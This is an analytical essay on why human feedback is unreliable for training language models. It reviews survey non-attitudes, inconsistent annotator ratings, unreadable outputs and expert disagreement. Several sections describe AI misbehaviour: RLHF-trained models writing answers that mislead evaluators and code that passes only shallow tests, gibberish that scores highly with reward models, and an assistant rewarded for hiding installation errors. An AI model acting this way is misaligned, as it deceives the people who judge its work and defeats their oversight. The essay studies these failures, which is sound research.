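Nobody can already have an opinion about a law that researchers have just made up. In 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati reported asking people about an imaginary Public Affairs Act. In the same year, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser reported a similar test with two real bills so obscure that almost nobody would have heard of them. *Fictitious issues revisited* (Sturgis and Smith, 2010) reviews these experiments and repeats them in Britain with two invented bills.

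| Question | Way to avoid taking a side | Share who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Invented Public Affairs Act, US | None offered | About a third |
| Invented Public Affairs Act, US | "No opinion" offered first | About one in ten |
| Obscure trade and monetary acts, US | None offered | About a third |
| Obscure trade and monetary acts, US | "No opinion" offered first | About one in ten |
| Invented Monetary Control Bill, Britain | "Neither support nor oppose" | 15% |
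| Invented Agricultural Trade Bill, Britain | "Neither support nor oppose" | 11% |

Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion* describes another of Bishop's surveys, in which 22% to 25% of people gave an opinion on repealing an invented "1995 Social Security Reform Act". An older story that 70% of the public had views on a "Metallic Metals Act" is apocryphal.

Offering "no opinion" first removed about two thirds of the opinions in the American studies. The British interviewers did not offer "don't know", but recorded it when people volunteered it. Between a fifth and a quarter of people chose the middle of the scale, and Sturgis and Smith suspect that many did so to express uncertainty without admitting ignorance. If so, a middle answer could come from someone who had considered a real bill and felt neutral, or from someone who had never heard of it.

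The people who took a side did not answer purely at random. Schuman and Presser found that their answers were related to how much they trusted the government, and that their spontaneous remarks showed they had a real issue in mind. They made "an educated (though wrong) guess" about the bill and then answered sincerely. In Britain, Labour supporters were significantly more likely than others to support the Agricultural Trade Bill. Sturgis and Smith suggest that people took it to be about aid and debt relief for poor countries, which were in the news. They acknowledge that this is speculation, because they did not ask people what they thought the bill would do.

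The link between people's answers and their party loyalty is better evidence that they weren't answering at random than the two-to-one split in favour of the Monetary Control Bill, since random answers can also favour one side, as a biased coin does. The link also means that these answers, like those about the letter S in static, carried information about the people who gave them.

People who said they were interested in politics were more likely to give an opinion on the invented bills. For the Agricultural Trade Bill, each step up the scale of interest raised the odds by about 150%, and the effect was stronger when people were asked about their interest first. People who had just claimed to be interested may have felt they ought to have a view. Those who did better on a short political quiz were less likely to give an opinion, although this result was clear for only one of the two bills.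 A team that wants labellers who admit ignorance would therefore do better to test their knowledge than to ask how interested they are.

### Nonsense questions with a yes/no answer

Children will answer a question even when it makes no sense. In *On Asking Children Bizarre Questions* (1980), Martin Hughes and Robert Grieve asked five- and seven-year-olds questions such as "Is milk bigger than water?" and "Is red heavier than yellow?" Nearly all the children answered, often by interpreting the question in a way that made sense to them.

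Waterman, Blades and Spencer, in *Do Children Try to Answer Nonsensical Questions?* (2000), found that children usually answered nonsensical yes/no questions, such as "Is a jumper angrier than a tree?" When the nonsensical question was open, such as "What do feet have for breakfast?", they mostly said that they did not know or did not understand. To answer an open question, they had to invent a reply rather than choose between yes and no.

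A child who answers "no" to the question about the jumper could be rightly rejecting the question, since jumpers do not get angry, but could also mean that the jumper is calmer than the tree. Someone comparing two unreadable chatbot replies cannot reject the question by answering either "the first is better" or "the second is better."

### Preferences made up on the spot

People may not have an answer until someone asks, even when the question makes sense and they care about the subject. *The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, reviews the evidence. In gambling experiments, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but then put a higher price on the second bet. If they had a fixed ranking, they should have favored the same bet both times. Instead, they seem to have focused more on the size of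 the prize when they were asked for a price.

Such constructed preferences differ from non-attitudes because they rest on real considerations. Someone choosing between a cautious reply and a frank one may value both qualities and favour whichever comes to mind first. If they choose the frank reply 75% of the time, it is reasonable to say they weakly prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this interpretation but distinguish such cases from those where the person has no preference and those where the answers depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the options.

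They tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences by judging whether the content gives people any basis for a preference. They have to judge the content because the answers can look the same in both cases.

### Rating the same reply twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing collections of ratings. For the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots. Participants wrote an opening prompt and rated up to four chatbots' replies by moving sliders between "Terrible" and "Perfect". They then continued with the chatbot they had rated highest, and rated two of its replies at each later turn. The software recorded the slider positions as scores from 1 to 100, but didn't show participants the numbers.

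For the second collection, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be for an AI system to give a helpful answer. A language model had written versions of many requests at 11 levels of harm, and the researchers chose prompts mostly from the middle levels, where they expected disagreement.

Ghafouri and colleagues needed to find cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. They then compared two prompts with embeddings u and v by their cosine similarity,

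cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction. A pair counted as similar above 0.9 in PRISM and above 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody had rated the same prompt twice. If one person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, the researchers called the pair inconsistent. This was true of 136 out of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

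The PRISM figure includes many pairs that are not true repeats. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, but the replies were identical in only 65. In the others, people may have given different scores because one reply was better. Kirk and colleagues compared the scores one person gave to identical replies to the same prompt and found an average difference of 5.8 points, which they attributed to imprecise use of the slider. Given that average, at most 39% of such pairs could differ by 15 points or more, and the true share is probably much smaller.

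Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 20%. One of their robustness checks uses the same similarity threshold but counts 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and finds 55% of them inconsistent. Matching on prompts alone would produce a large pool like this, because participants rated several different replies to each prompt. If that is where the 56% comes from, much of the apparent inconsistency may be people correctly telling good replies from bad ones.

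The researchers looked more closely at the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the prompt, the reply and the chatbot were all the same. The two scores in each pair differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these pairs into four categories. One category, "measurement artifact", covers people who seem to have misread the reply or misunderstood the task.

| Category | Cases | Example | One person's scores |
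|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the prompt | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

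The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 cases, but we can't infer from this how common non-attitudes are in PRISM, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. They acknowledge this. The selection could also miss non-attitudes, since someone with no opinion who always leaves the slider in the same place would look consistent.

The categories also depend on how the researchers read each exchange. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings, thanks and similar remarks as non-attitudes, and they take this link between content and category as support for their scheme. But the link comes partly from their method, because they asked of each case whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. A person might rate a greeting at 100 because nothing is wrong with it, and at 50 because it achieves so little. That person would be unsure how to use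 the scale, which is different from having no preference. The score of 10 is harder to explain this way.

Ghafouri and colleagues say the repeated ratings came from different occasions, but PRISM showed two replies from the same chatbot at each turn after the first, so some of the identical replies may have appeared on the same screen. Someone who saw the same text twice might have lowered one slider just to choose between them. This could not explain all three "Hello" scores, because each of those screens showed only two replies.

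### Rating the same request in different words

All 673 comparisons in PluriHarms come from just seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the prompts in three pairs were the same request in different words, and that one prompt was more harmful than the other in the remaining four. For example, one of those four pairs had a prompt about how a school records its students' grades and another about what personal details it keeps about them.

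People should give different scores to prompts that differ in harm. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs, the person had rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, and the researchers count these pairs as consistent in their closer analysis. Reclassifying them lowers the inconsistent share from 36% to about 20%.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test. Across these pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of comparisons. The share was 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 22% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software, and 5% for two questions about the education of executives at Goldman Sachs. One person rated one version of the reactor request 100 and the other 0.

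The researchers attribute these differences to wording. But nobody rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how much the scores would have changed anyway. The two software prompts averaged 48 and 49, so the wording did not shift scores in a consistent direction. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, which suggests that wording did matter there, unless people saw a real difference missed by the single researcher who decided which prompts were equivalent.

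In a follow-up survey, 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts from PluriHarms. The average score changed significantly for one pair but not for the other.

### Would removing inconsistent raters change the verdicts?

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether unstable ratings affect the conclusions that a developer would draw. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each person and theme

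inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme ÷ average variance of equally many of their ratings picked at random

A ratio near 1 means the person's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The half of the annotators with lower ratios rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not harmless noise, because less consistent annotators also judge prompts more permissively.

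This ratio does not measure whether someone gives different answers to the same question. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests at different levels of harm, so prompts on the same theme should not all get the same score. Someone who rates five privacy requests at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to how serious they are will have a higher ratio than someone with the same overall spread of ratings who gives all five an 80. Some of the annotators counted as inconsistent may therefore have been better at distinguishing levels of harm.

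To see how verdicts would change, the researchers simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators, and called a prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. According to the main text, filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the verdict on 18.6% of prompts. But in the appendix, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) changed when the panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28, or 18.7%.

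Either figure would matter to a developer, but neither shows that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. The filter removes half of the annotators, and removing a random half would also change some verdicts on borderline prompts. The researchers do not report a comparison with random removal.

### Inattention and richer noise models

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention does not explain the inconsistent ratings, because the inconsistencies persist among people who passed attention checks and depend on the wording and type of content. They do not report a separate analysis to support this, but the data from PluriHarms offer some support. After Li and colleagues excluded eight people who failed any of three attention checks, the remaining 100 gave clearly harmful prompts an average of 92 and clearly benign ones an average of 7, so they cannot have been answering at random throughout.

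Three checks could still miss occasional lapses in attention. Someone whose attention wandered on one prompt in ten would pass all three at least 73% of the time, and would lapse on at least one prompt in 19% of pairs. But random lapses should affect all pairs about equally, and the same people gave very different scores to 5% of the Goldman Sachs pairs and more than 20% of the technical ones. Random lapses can therefore explain only a small part of the inconsistency on the technical prompts. However, people may have skimmed those prompts because they were hard to follow, which would make it difficult to separate inattention from lack of knowledge.

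Inattention explains some cases in PRISM. The paper suggests that a person who gave a score of 47 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt had not read it.

Another objection is that engineers can already handle unreliable answers with a better statistical model. The standard formula for preferences can include a reliability β for each annotator a:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x, a) = σ(β_a [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])

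If β is zero, the annotator chooses each reply half the time regardless of the scores, so their answers have no effect on the scores. A model can also give each question its own reliability, which would allow for an annotator who has views on politics but not on greetings.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that the different kinds of response need different treatment. For example, non-attitudes should be left out, whereas a misleading task needs redesigning. They add that a standard noise model is poorly suited to errors that lean towards permissive judgments. This second point is weaker, because a model can include a term for how lenient each annotator is. A more serious limitation is that the formula can estimate only how well a person's answers fit the scores, so annotators who share a bias towards longer replies will count as highly reliable.

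### Do unstable ratings still teach a model anything?

Ghafouri and colleagues did not retrain a reward model, so they leave open whether removing or down-weighting unstable answers would improve one. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *PRISM-X*. They trained a language model on the pooled PRISM ratings, then invited 530 of the original participants back after two years for a blind comparison of this model with the untrained version and two personalised models.

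When people saw one reply from each of the four models, they chose the reply from the model trained on pooled ratings 28.5% of the time and the untrained model's reply 22% of the time. The PRISM ratings therefore contained some information about what people would choose later, despite the inconsistencies. But the trained model wrote longer replies, and the odds that people would choose a reply rose 57% with each additional 100 characters. Adjusting for length considerably reduced the trained model's advantage.

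The participants' general views had changed little. Two years earlier they had written short descriptions of how an AI system should behave, and 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. This is a weak test of stability, because it is easier to approve of one's own words than to come up with them again. In a stricter test, participants both scored and ranked their conversations with the four models. The two methods gave the same favourite in 69% of trials, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Most people apparently preferred the same model whichever way they were asked, but in nearly a third of trials the favourite depended on the method.

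## What does feedback measure when people cannot read or check the output?

The people who rated chatbot replies for PRISM could at least read them. Language models can also produce text that nobody can read, and text that reads well but would take hours to check.

### Fragments and scrambled text

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, made unreadable text by deleting words. They used three tasks: answering questions about a paragraph, answering questions about a picture, and deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. They defined the importance of a word as the drop in the model's confidence when that word is missing:

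g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x₋ᵢ)

A word's importance is how much the model's confidence in its answer falls when that word is removed from the text. A program repeatedly removed one of the least important words, stopping when any further deletion would change the model's answer. Often only one or two words remained. For example, the program shortened "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 78% to 91%.

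The researchers then took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowdworkers saw the full text and another saw the fragments. The model gave the same correct answers to both versions.

| Task | People's accuracy with the full text | With the fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph (overlap with the correct answer) | 81% | 32% |
| Question about a picture | 76% | 41% |
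| Second sentence follows from the first | 76% | 28% |
| Second sentence contradicts the first | 76% | 61% |
| Neither | 55% | 53% |

People did almost as well on the "neither" cases with fragments as with full sentences, probably because "neither" is a natural choice for someone who cannot tell. If people's answers had been unrelated to the true relationship, their accuracies on the three kinds of sentence pair would add up to 100%. They add up to 141% with fragments and 208% with full sentences, so the fragments still gave people some information.

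Some of the errors may also have been sensible answers. In one example, the first sentence describes a man and a woman dancing in the street, and the second contradicts it by describing two men dancing. The program cut the second sentence down to "dancing". This does follow from the first sentence, but someone who gives that answer is marked wrong under the original label. The same problem arose with altered photographs that no longer looked like their original category.

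Text that looks like nonsense can also contain a message. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of a sentence, added exclamation marks and then repeatedly replaced pieces of the text. They kept the replacements that made two language models more likely to reconstruct the original sentence. A sentence about the stock price of a company called GoldMine became a jumble of English, German and computer code.

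Five other models then answered questions using only the scrambled text. When the text described invented facts, they were right 80% of the time on average, compared with 98% for the original text and 54% for text that had only been through the initial shuffling. On simple arithmetic problems, they averaged 54% with the scrambled text, 88% with the original and 27% with the shuffled text. The search had therefore preserved information that models could use, including models not involved in the search.

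The researchers also trained models on 1,000 scrambled instructions paired with ordinary answers. These models followed normal instructions about as well as models trained on readable versions. This is weaker evidence that the models understood the scrambled text, because much of what they learned may have come from the ordinary answers. On one test of common-sense questions, the smallest model scored 60% after training with blank instructions and 58% after training with scrambled ones, but the largest model did much better with scrambled instructions.

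Duan and colleagues describe the strings as incomprehensible to people, but their printed examples still contain many of the original words, so a patient reader could probably guess that GoldMine's stock had moved by 20%. For a harder string, a person's answer might be a pure guess even though the text has a definite meaning. In that case, as with blurred photographs, the original's label is more useful than the person's answer.

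When a model garbles text on its own, there is no readable original. A comment on the forum post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes OpenAI's reasoning model o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its notes. The commenter doubts that this is efficient shorthand, since there would be no reason to repeat a word, and guesses that the model's style drifted because nothing in training rewarded normal writing. A rater could still check the model's final answer but would have no basis for judging whether notes like these support it.

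### Why training can produce unreadable text

A reward model will score any string, including one unlike anything its labellers saw. The labels constrain its scores for texts similar to the ones people compared, but its scores for very different texts depend on how it happens to extrapolate. Reinforcement learning then searches for outputs that score highly, much as the evolutionary algorithm searched for images that a classifier would label as a starfish with high confidence.

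Zhang, Huo and colleagues found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) that a reward model at the top of a public ranking gave random strings low scores but scored some optimised gibberish above good answers.

People can easily tell gibberish from a good answer, so comparing the two would give a clear and informative label. Comparing two pieces of gibberish is much less useful. If people choose at random, training brings the reward model's scores for the two replies together, but scores of 40 and 40 fit those choices as well as 0 and 0. The reward model cannot learn from these labels that both replies are worse than ordinary text, however many people provide them.

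Developers often limit the search by penalising a model for moving too far from its starting point. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early study of this kind of training, used the reward

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where r is the reward model's score for reply y to prompt x, π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training writes that reply, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have written it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

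The model that maximizes this reward writes each reply with a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the starting model was a million times less likely to write one reply than another. The rarer reply becomes equally common if its score is higher by β × ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. For that to happen by mistake, the reward model must overrate the rarer reply by nearly 14 points if β is 1, but by only 0.14 points if β is 0.01.

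Researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts by optimising them against a reward model, using penalties of different strengths to vary the amount of optimisation. Labellers then compared the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, labellers liked them less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with labellers' preferences.

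The labellers could still judge these summaries, and their answers showed a decline in quality that the reward model's scores did not. The reward model had seemed reliable on ordinary summaries, where a large version agreed with labellers almost as often as they agreed with one another (67%). But it was biased towards longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version 63% of the time, compared with 76% for human evaluators. Optimisation can exaggerate a modest bias like this one, because the model in training is rewarded for exploiting it in every reply.

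ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap, also became less informative. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models that had not been trained on human feedback, but on only about 50%, the rate expected by chance, for a model that had. A measure can therefore be somewhat informative about ordinary outputs but uninformative about those of a newly trained model.

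### Readable answers that are hard to check

Optimisation can also favour text that looks good to people. In an example from *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a reward model placed a wrong answer to a mathematical problem in the top 0.2% of the answers it scored. The answer was long and contained several steps of reasoning. A labeller who judged it by its detail and structure could make the same mistake.

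Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, point out that many practical tasks have no automatic check of correctness, and that human evaluation becomes more expensive as models produce longer reasoning and take more steps.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, measured how well people judged such answers before and after the model's training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had the passage and three minutes to judge the answer, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary speed. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on test cases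 they wrote.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, one that had learned from people's verdicts on arguments like these and one that had learned from general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded the model for any program that passed the two easiest tests, because students in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

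The table shows how often evaluators approved a wrong answer, and how often they misjudged an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The first measure covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | All verdicts mistaken, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
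| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Approval of wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Overall approval also rose by 6 to 14 points while correctness barely improved, so a developer who looked only at approval would have seen progress.

The reading verdicts carried little information even before training. If half of the answers in the second row were correct, evaluators would have approved correct answers about 18 percentage points more often than wrong ones before training, and about 4 points more often afterwards. The information in each verdict would have fallen from about 0.02 bits to 0.001 bits, as little as people gave when they chose the more cat-like of two altered omelette images. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

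Carelessness does not seem to explain the decline. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and they spent the full three minutes on the reading task before and after training. On the programs, they spent slightly more time and wrote slightly more tests after training.

After training, errors in the answers were harder to detect. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. On one programming problem, the trained model's program passed every test that an evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58% of the full set but usually failed an evaluator's first test. The trained model's programs also tended to be harder to read.

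In the programming results, students' verdicts tracked whether a program passed simple tests more closely than whether it was correct. Their correlation was 0.59 with passing the two easiest tests and 0.49 with correctness. Verdicts from different students had a correlation of 0.63 with each other.

### Did the experiment show ordinary training at work?

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code behind these results. They found that the reward models in the reading task received the question, the two options and the argument, but not the story. The models could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it against the story.

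The model in training rarely had enough of the story to answer the question either. The code cut its input to about 480 tokens. When the critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the information needed to answer. In the critics' rerun of the original training, the model chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. It could earn a higher reward by arguing better but not by finding the right answer.

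The critics then repaired one of the three setups, the reading task with the general reward model. They supplied the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

They attribute the original pattern, in which reward rose while accuracy fell, entirely to the missing text. Their control experiment does not quite fit this explanation. When they removed the text again while keeping the newer model and the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly, but the older model or the way it was prompted must explain some of the fall in accuracy.

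According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since human evaluators cannot read everything either, and that judges in earlier research had also worked without the full story. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help in checking an argument, and that the original paper had never mentioned the restriction. The comparison with human evaluators is also inexact. The people in this study had the passage, though little time to read it, so the reward models had less information than the people they stood in for.

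The critics did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would approve more or fewer of the repaired model's wrong answers, which still made up 28% of the total. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but think the original experiment greatly exaggerates its effect in normal practice.

Their criticism is strong evidence against treating the figures as typical of RLHF. It matters less for the study's findings about human labels, because real evaluators approved most of the wrong answers in the reading task, however the model came to write them.

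### When a failure looks like a success

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when evaluators see only part of what an AI system did. In their theory, an evaluator sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. The evaluator then compares two observations by the value they expect behind each one:

P(o ≻ o′) = σ(E[G | o] − E[G | o′])

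Here G is the true value of what happened, E[G | o] is the evaluator's expected value of G after seeing o, and σ is the logistic function from the standard preference formula.

In an example based on one of theirs, an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. When the installation fails, the assistant can either show the error message or hide it. A success is worth 2 points to the user, a failure with a visible error 0, and a hidden failure −1 because the user will waste time discovering it. An evaluator who sees a log without errors believes there is an 80% chance the installation worked, so the log seems worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−1) = 1.4 points.

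| What happened | What the evaluator sees | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | No error | 2 | 1.4 |
| It failed and the assistant showed the error | An error | 0 | 0 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | No error | −1 | 1.4 |

About 80% of the time, the evaluator prefers a log without errors to one with an error. They choose at random between a success and a hidden failure because the two logs are identical. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns the scores in the last column.

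An honest assistant is worth 1 point on average, but the reward model gives it 0.7. An assistant that always hides errors is worth 0.5 but gets 1.4. Training will therefore teach the assistant to hide errors, even though the evaluator dislikes hidden errors and answers every question sincerely.

A more suspicious evaluator would not solve the problem. Hiding errors still raises the reward unless the evaluator believes that fewer than a third of clean logs come from real successes. An evaluator that suspicious considers a clean log worse than a visible error. The reward model then penalises successful installations too, because a success and a hidden failure produce the same log and must get the same score.

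Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the system looks better than the best alternative because evaluators overestimate it more. They also define the opposite fault, overjustification, in which a system gives up real value to stop evaluators from underestimating it. Their example is a doctoral student who spends all of an hour-long weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, when 15 minutes would have left time to plan the next steps. Lang and colleagues prove that if each course of events always produces the same observation, a system that looks best to evaluators but is not truly best must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best system that does not look best.

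A developer could try to correct for what evaluators cannot see. Suppose the learner knows that the evaluator's belief is exactly 80%. It can then work out that

0.8 × value of a success + 0.2 × value of a hidden failure = 1.4

The true values, 2 for a success and −1 for a hidden failure, satisfy this equation. But so do 1 and 3, which would mean the user prefers hidden failures to successes. More comparisons of the same kind will only confirm the total of 1.4. Lang and colleagues call the remaining uncertainty ambiguity and give a general formula for it.

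In other situations the ambiguity disappears, because the same events also occur in sequences where evaluators' choices show how valuable those events are. The researchers simulated four cases. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong behaviour in all of them, while a learner that knew the evaluator's beliefs chose correctly in three, though one of those was luck. A real developer would have to estimate those beliefs, which may differ between evaluators.

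The theory also shows when incomplete observation does no harm. An evaluator who knew which assistant in the example hid its errors would give a clean log 2 points if it came from the honest assistant and 0.5 if it came from the deceptive one. The honest assistant would then average 1 point and the deceptive one 0.5, their true values. The evaluator still could not tell a success from a hidden failure in any single case, but could correctly judge which assistant was better.

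### Do experts agree about difficult outputs?

Expertise should help when an output has a right answer that is hard to find, but it may help less when the answer depends on future events or on what counts as a good output.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by a language model. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The team measured agreement by checking each preference against the scores of the researchers in the other pair.

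Before the discussions, agreement was 53%, only slightly better than chance. It rose to 68% for revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. The 68% figure compares one pair's preferences with the other pair's, so discussion cannot have raised it merely by making the two people in a pair conform to each other. Some of the original disagreements came from simple misreadings, which discussion could correct. But selecting confident answers also raised agreement, so the increase does not measure the effect of discussion alone.

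The team then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, including pairs that answered different questions. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. For this estimate, they picked a researcher at random to score each proposal, so the two scores in a comparison often came from different people. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. Both figures come from unusually clear comparisons, so they don't measure how often experts agree about research proposals in general.

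If one proposal in every pair were better and researchers made independent mistakes, 53% agreement would imply about 62% accuracy, or roughly 0.04 bits of information per judgment, and 77% agreement would imply about 87% accuracy, or roughly 0.43 bits. But nobody has carried out all the proposals to see which led to better research, so some of the agreement could come from a shared bias toward ambitious plans.

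Psychiatrists disagreed even more in Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. Three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about mental health problems, scoring each reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including empathy, correctness and potential for harm. They had first practised using the scales together in a 90-minute session.

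The researchers measured reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that came from real differences between replies. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Reliability was low partly because some psychiatrists gave higher ratings than others. Their averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, and this measure counts such differences as disagreement even if two people rank the replies in the same order. Reliability would also be low if most replies were about equally good.

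The experts disagreed more deeply about "boundaries and ethical disclaimers." Expert C, a psychiatrist, gave 92% of the replies a 2, including nearly all of those that Expert A gave a 4. Expert C explained in an interview that a high score required the chatbot to state that it was an AI and not a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

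Expert C's explanation fits the scores well, since few of the replies contained such a statement, although people can invent reasons for their ratings afterwards. Both experts apparently applied clear rules, so asking them to rate the replies again would probably change little. They disagreed about what the chatbot ought to do. A reward model trained on their average would learn that a reply with scores of 2 and 4 deserves a 3, which neither expert thought.

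Jafari and colleagues found that experts' ratings deviated most for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations, by 0.602 points on average, followed by replies about suicide (0.598) and self-harm (0.566). The differences between topics were small, as the lowest figure, for replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), was 0.461. They nevertheless conclude that experts disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, where mistakes are most dangerous.

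The psychiatrists also had less information than they would have about a patient. They saw only a message and a reply, without the person's history, tone of voice or circumstances, and could not follow what the person did next. The same reply might lead one person to seek help and another to end the conversation. Some of the disagreement may therefore have come from different guesses about the person, which the psychiatrists could not check.

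## Does the intended concept cover such cases at all?

Two psychiatrists who apply different rules to the same chatbot reply may both have read it correctly. To call one of them mistaken, we would need a right answer about what good boundaries are for a chatbot, and perhaps nobody has settled that. In the 1940s and 1950s, three philosophers used strange examples to argue that ordinary concepts do not give a right answer for every case.

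### Giant cats, exploding goldfinches and vanishing chairs

Friedrich Waismann asked in 1945 what we should say if the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. We might call it a new species, or a cat with extraordinary properties. He argued that our use of the word "cat" does not settle which description is right, and he called this open texture. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, give a more exact definition, on which a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies.

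Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. No such rule can remove a word's open texture, because people cannot foresee every case where it will be unclear whether the word applies. For example, a substance could pass all the chemical tests for gold and also emit a new kind of radiation.

Shapiro and Roberts also discuss the word "mother", an example from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. People used to take it for granted that the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once technology allowed these to be two different women, the old use of the word could not determine which of them was the real mother.

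A computer's blend of a 5 and a 7 has both problems. It is vague because the blend can change from one digit to the other in tiny steps, though a team could agree on a cutoff. It also resembles the case of the mother. With an ordinary digit, what the writer meant nearly always matches what readers see. People can read the blend, but nobody wrote it, and a cutoff does not tell us whether such an image can be a 5 at all.

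Austin (1946), in *Other Minds*, imagines that we have made sure a bird is a real goldfinch, and then it explodes or quotes Virginia Woolf. He thinks we would not know what to say, but we would not say we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch. He is arguing against the idea that calling something a goldfinch is a prediction, which later events could always prove wrong. He thinks later events can instead make us revise our ideas about goldfinches.

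In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a chair that disappears when someone goes to fetch it, reappears so that people can touch it, and then disappears again. We have no rules for whether to call this a chair. He argues that we never missed such rules and that "chair" has a meaning without them. Similarly, he says we do not know the boundaries of "game" because nobody has drawn any. Someone could draw one for a special purpose, but they would be creating a new, related concept rather than finding an existing boundary.

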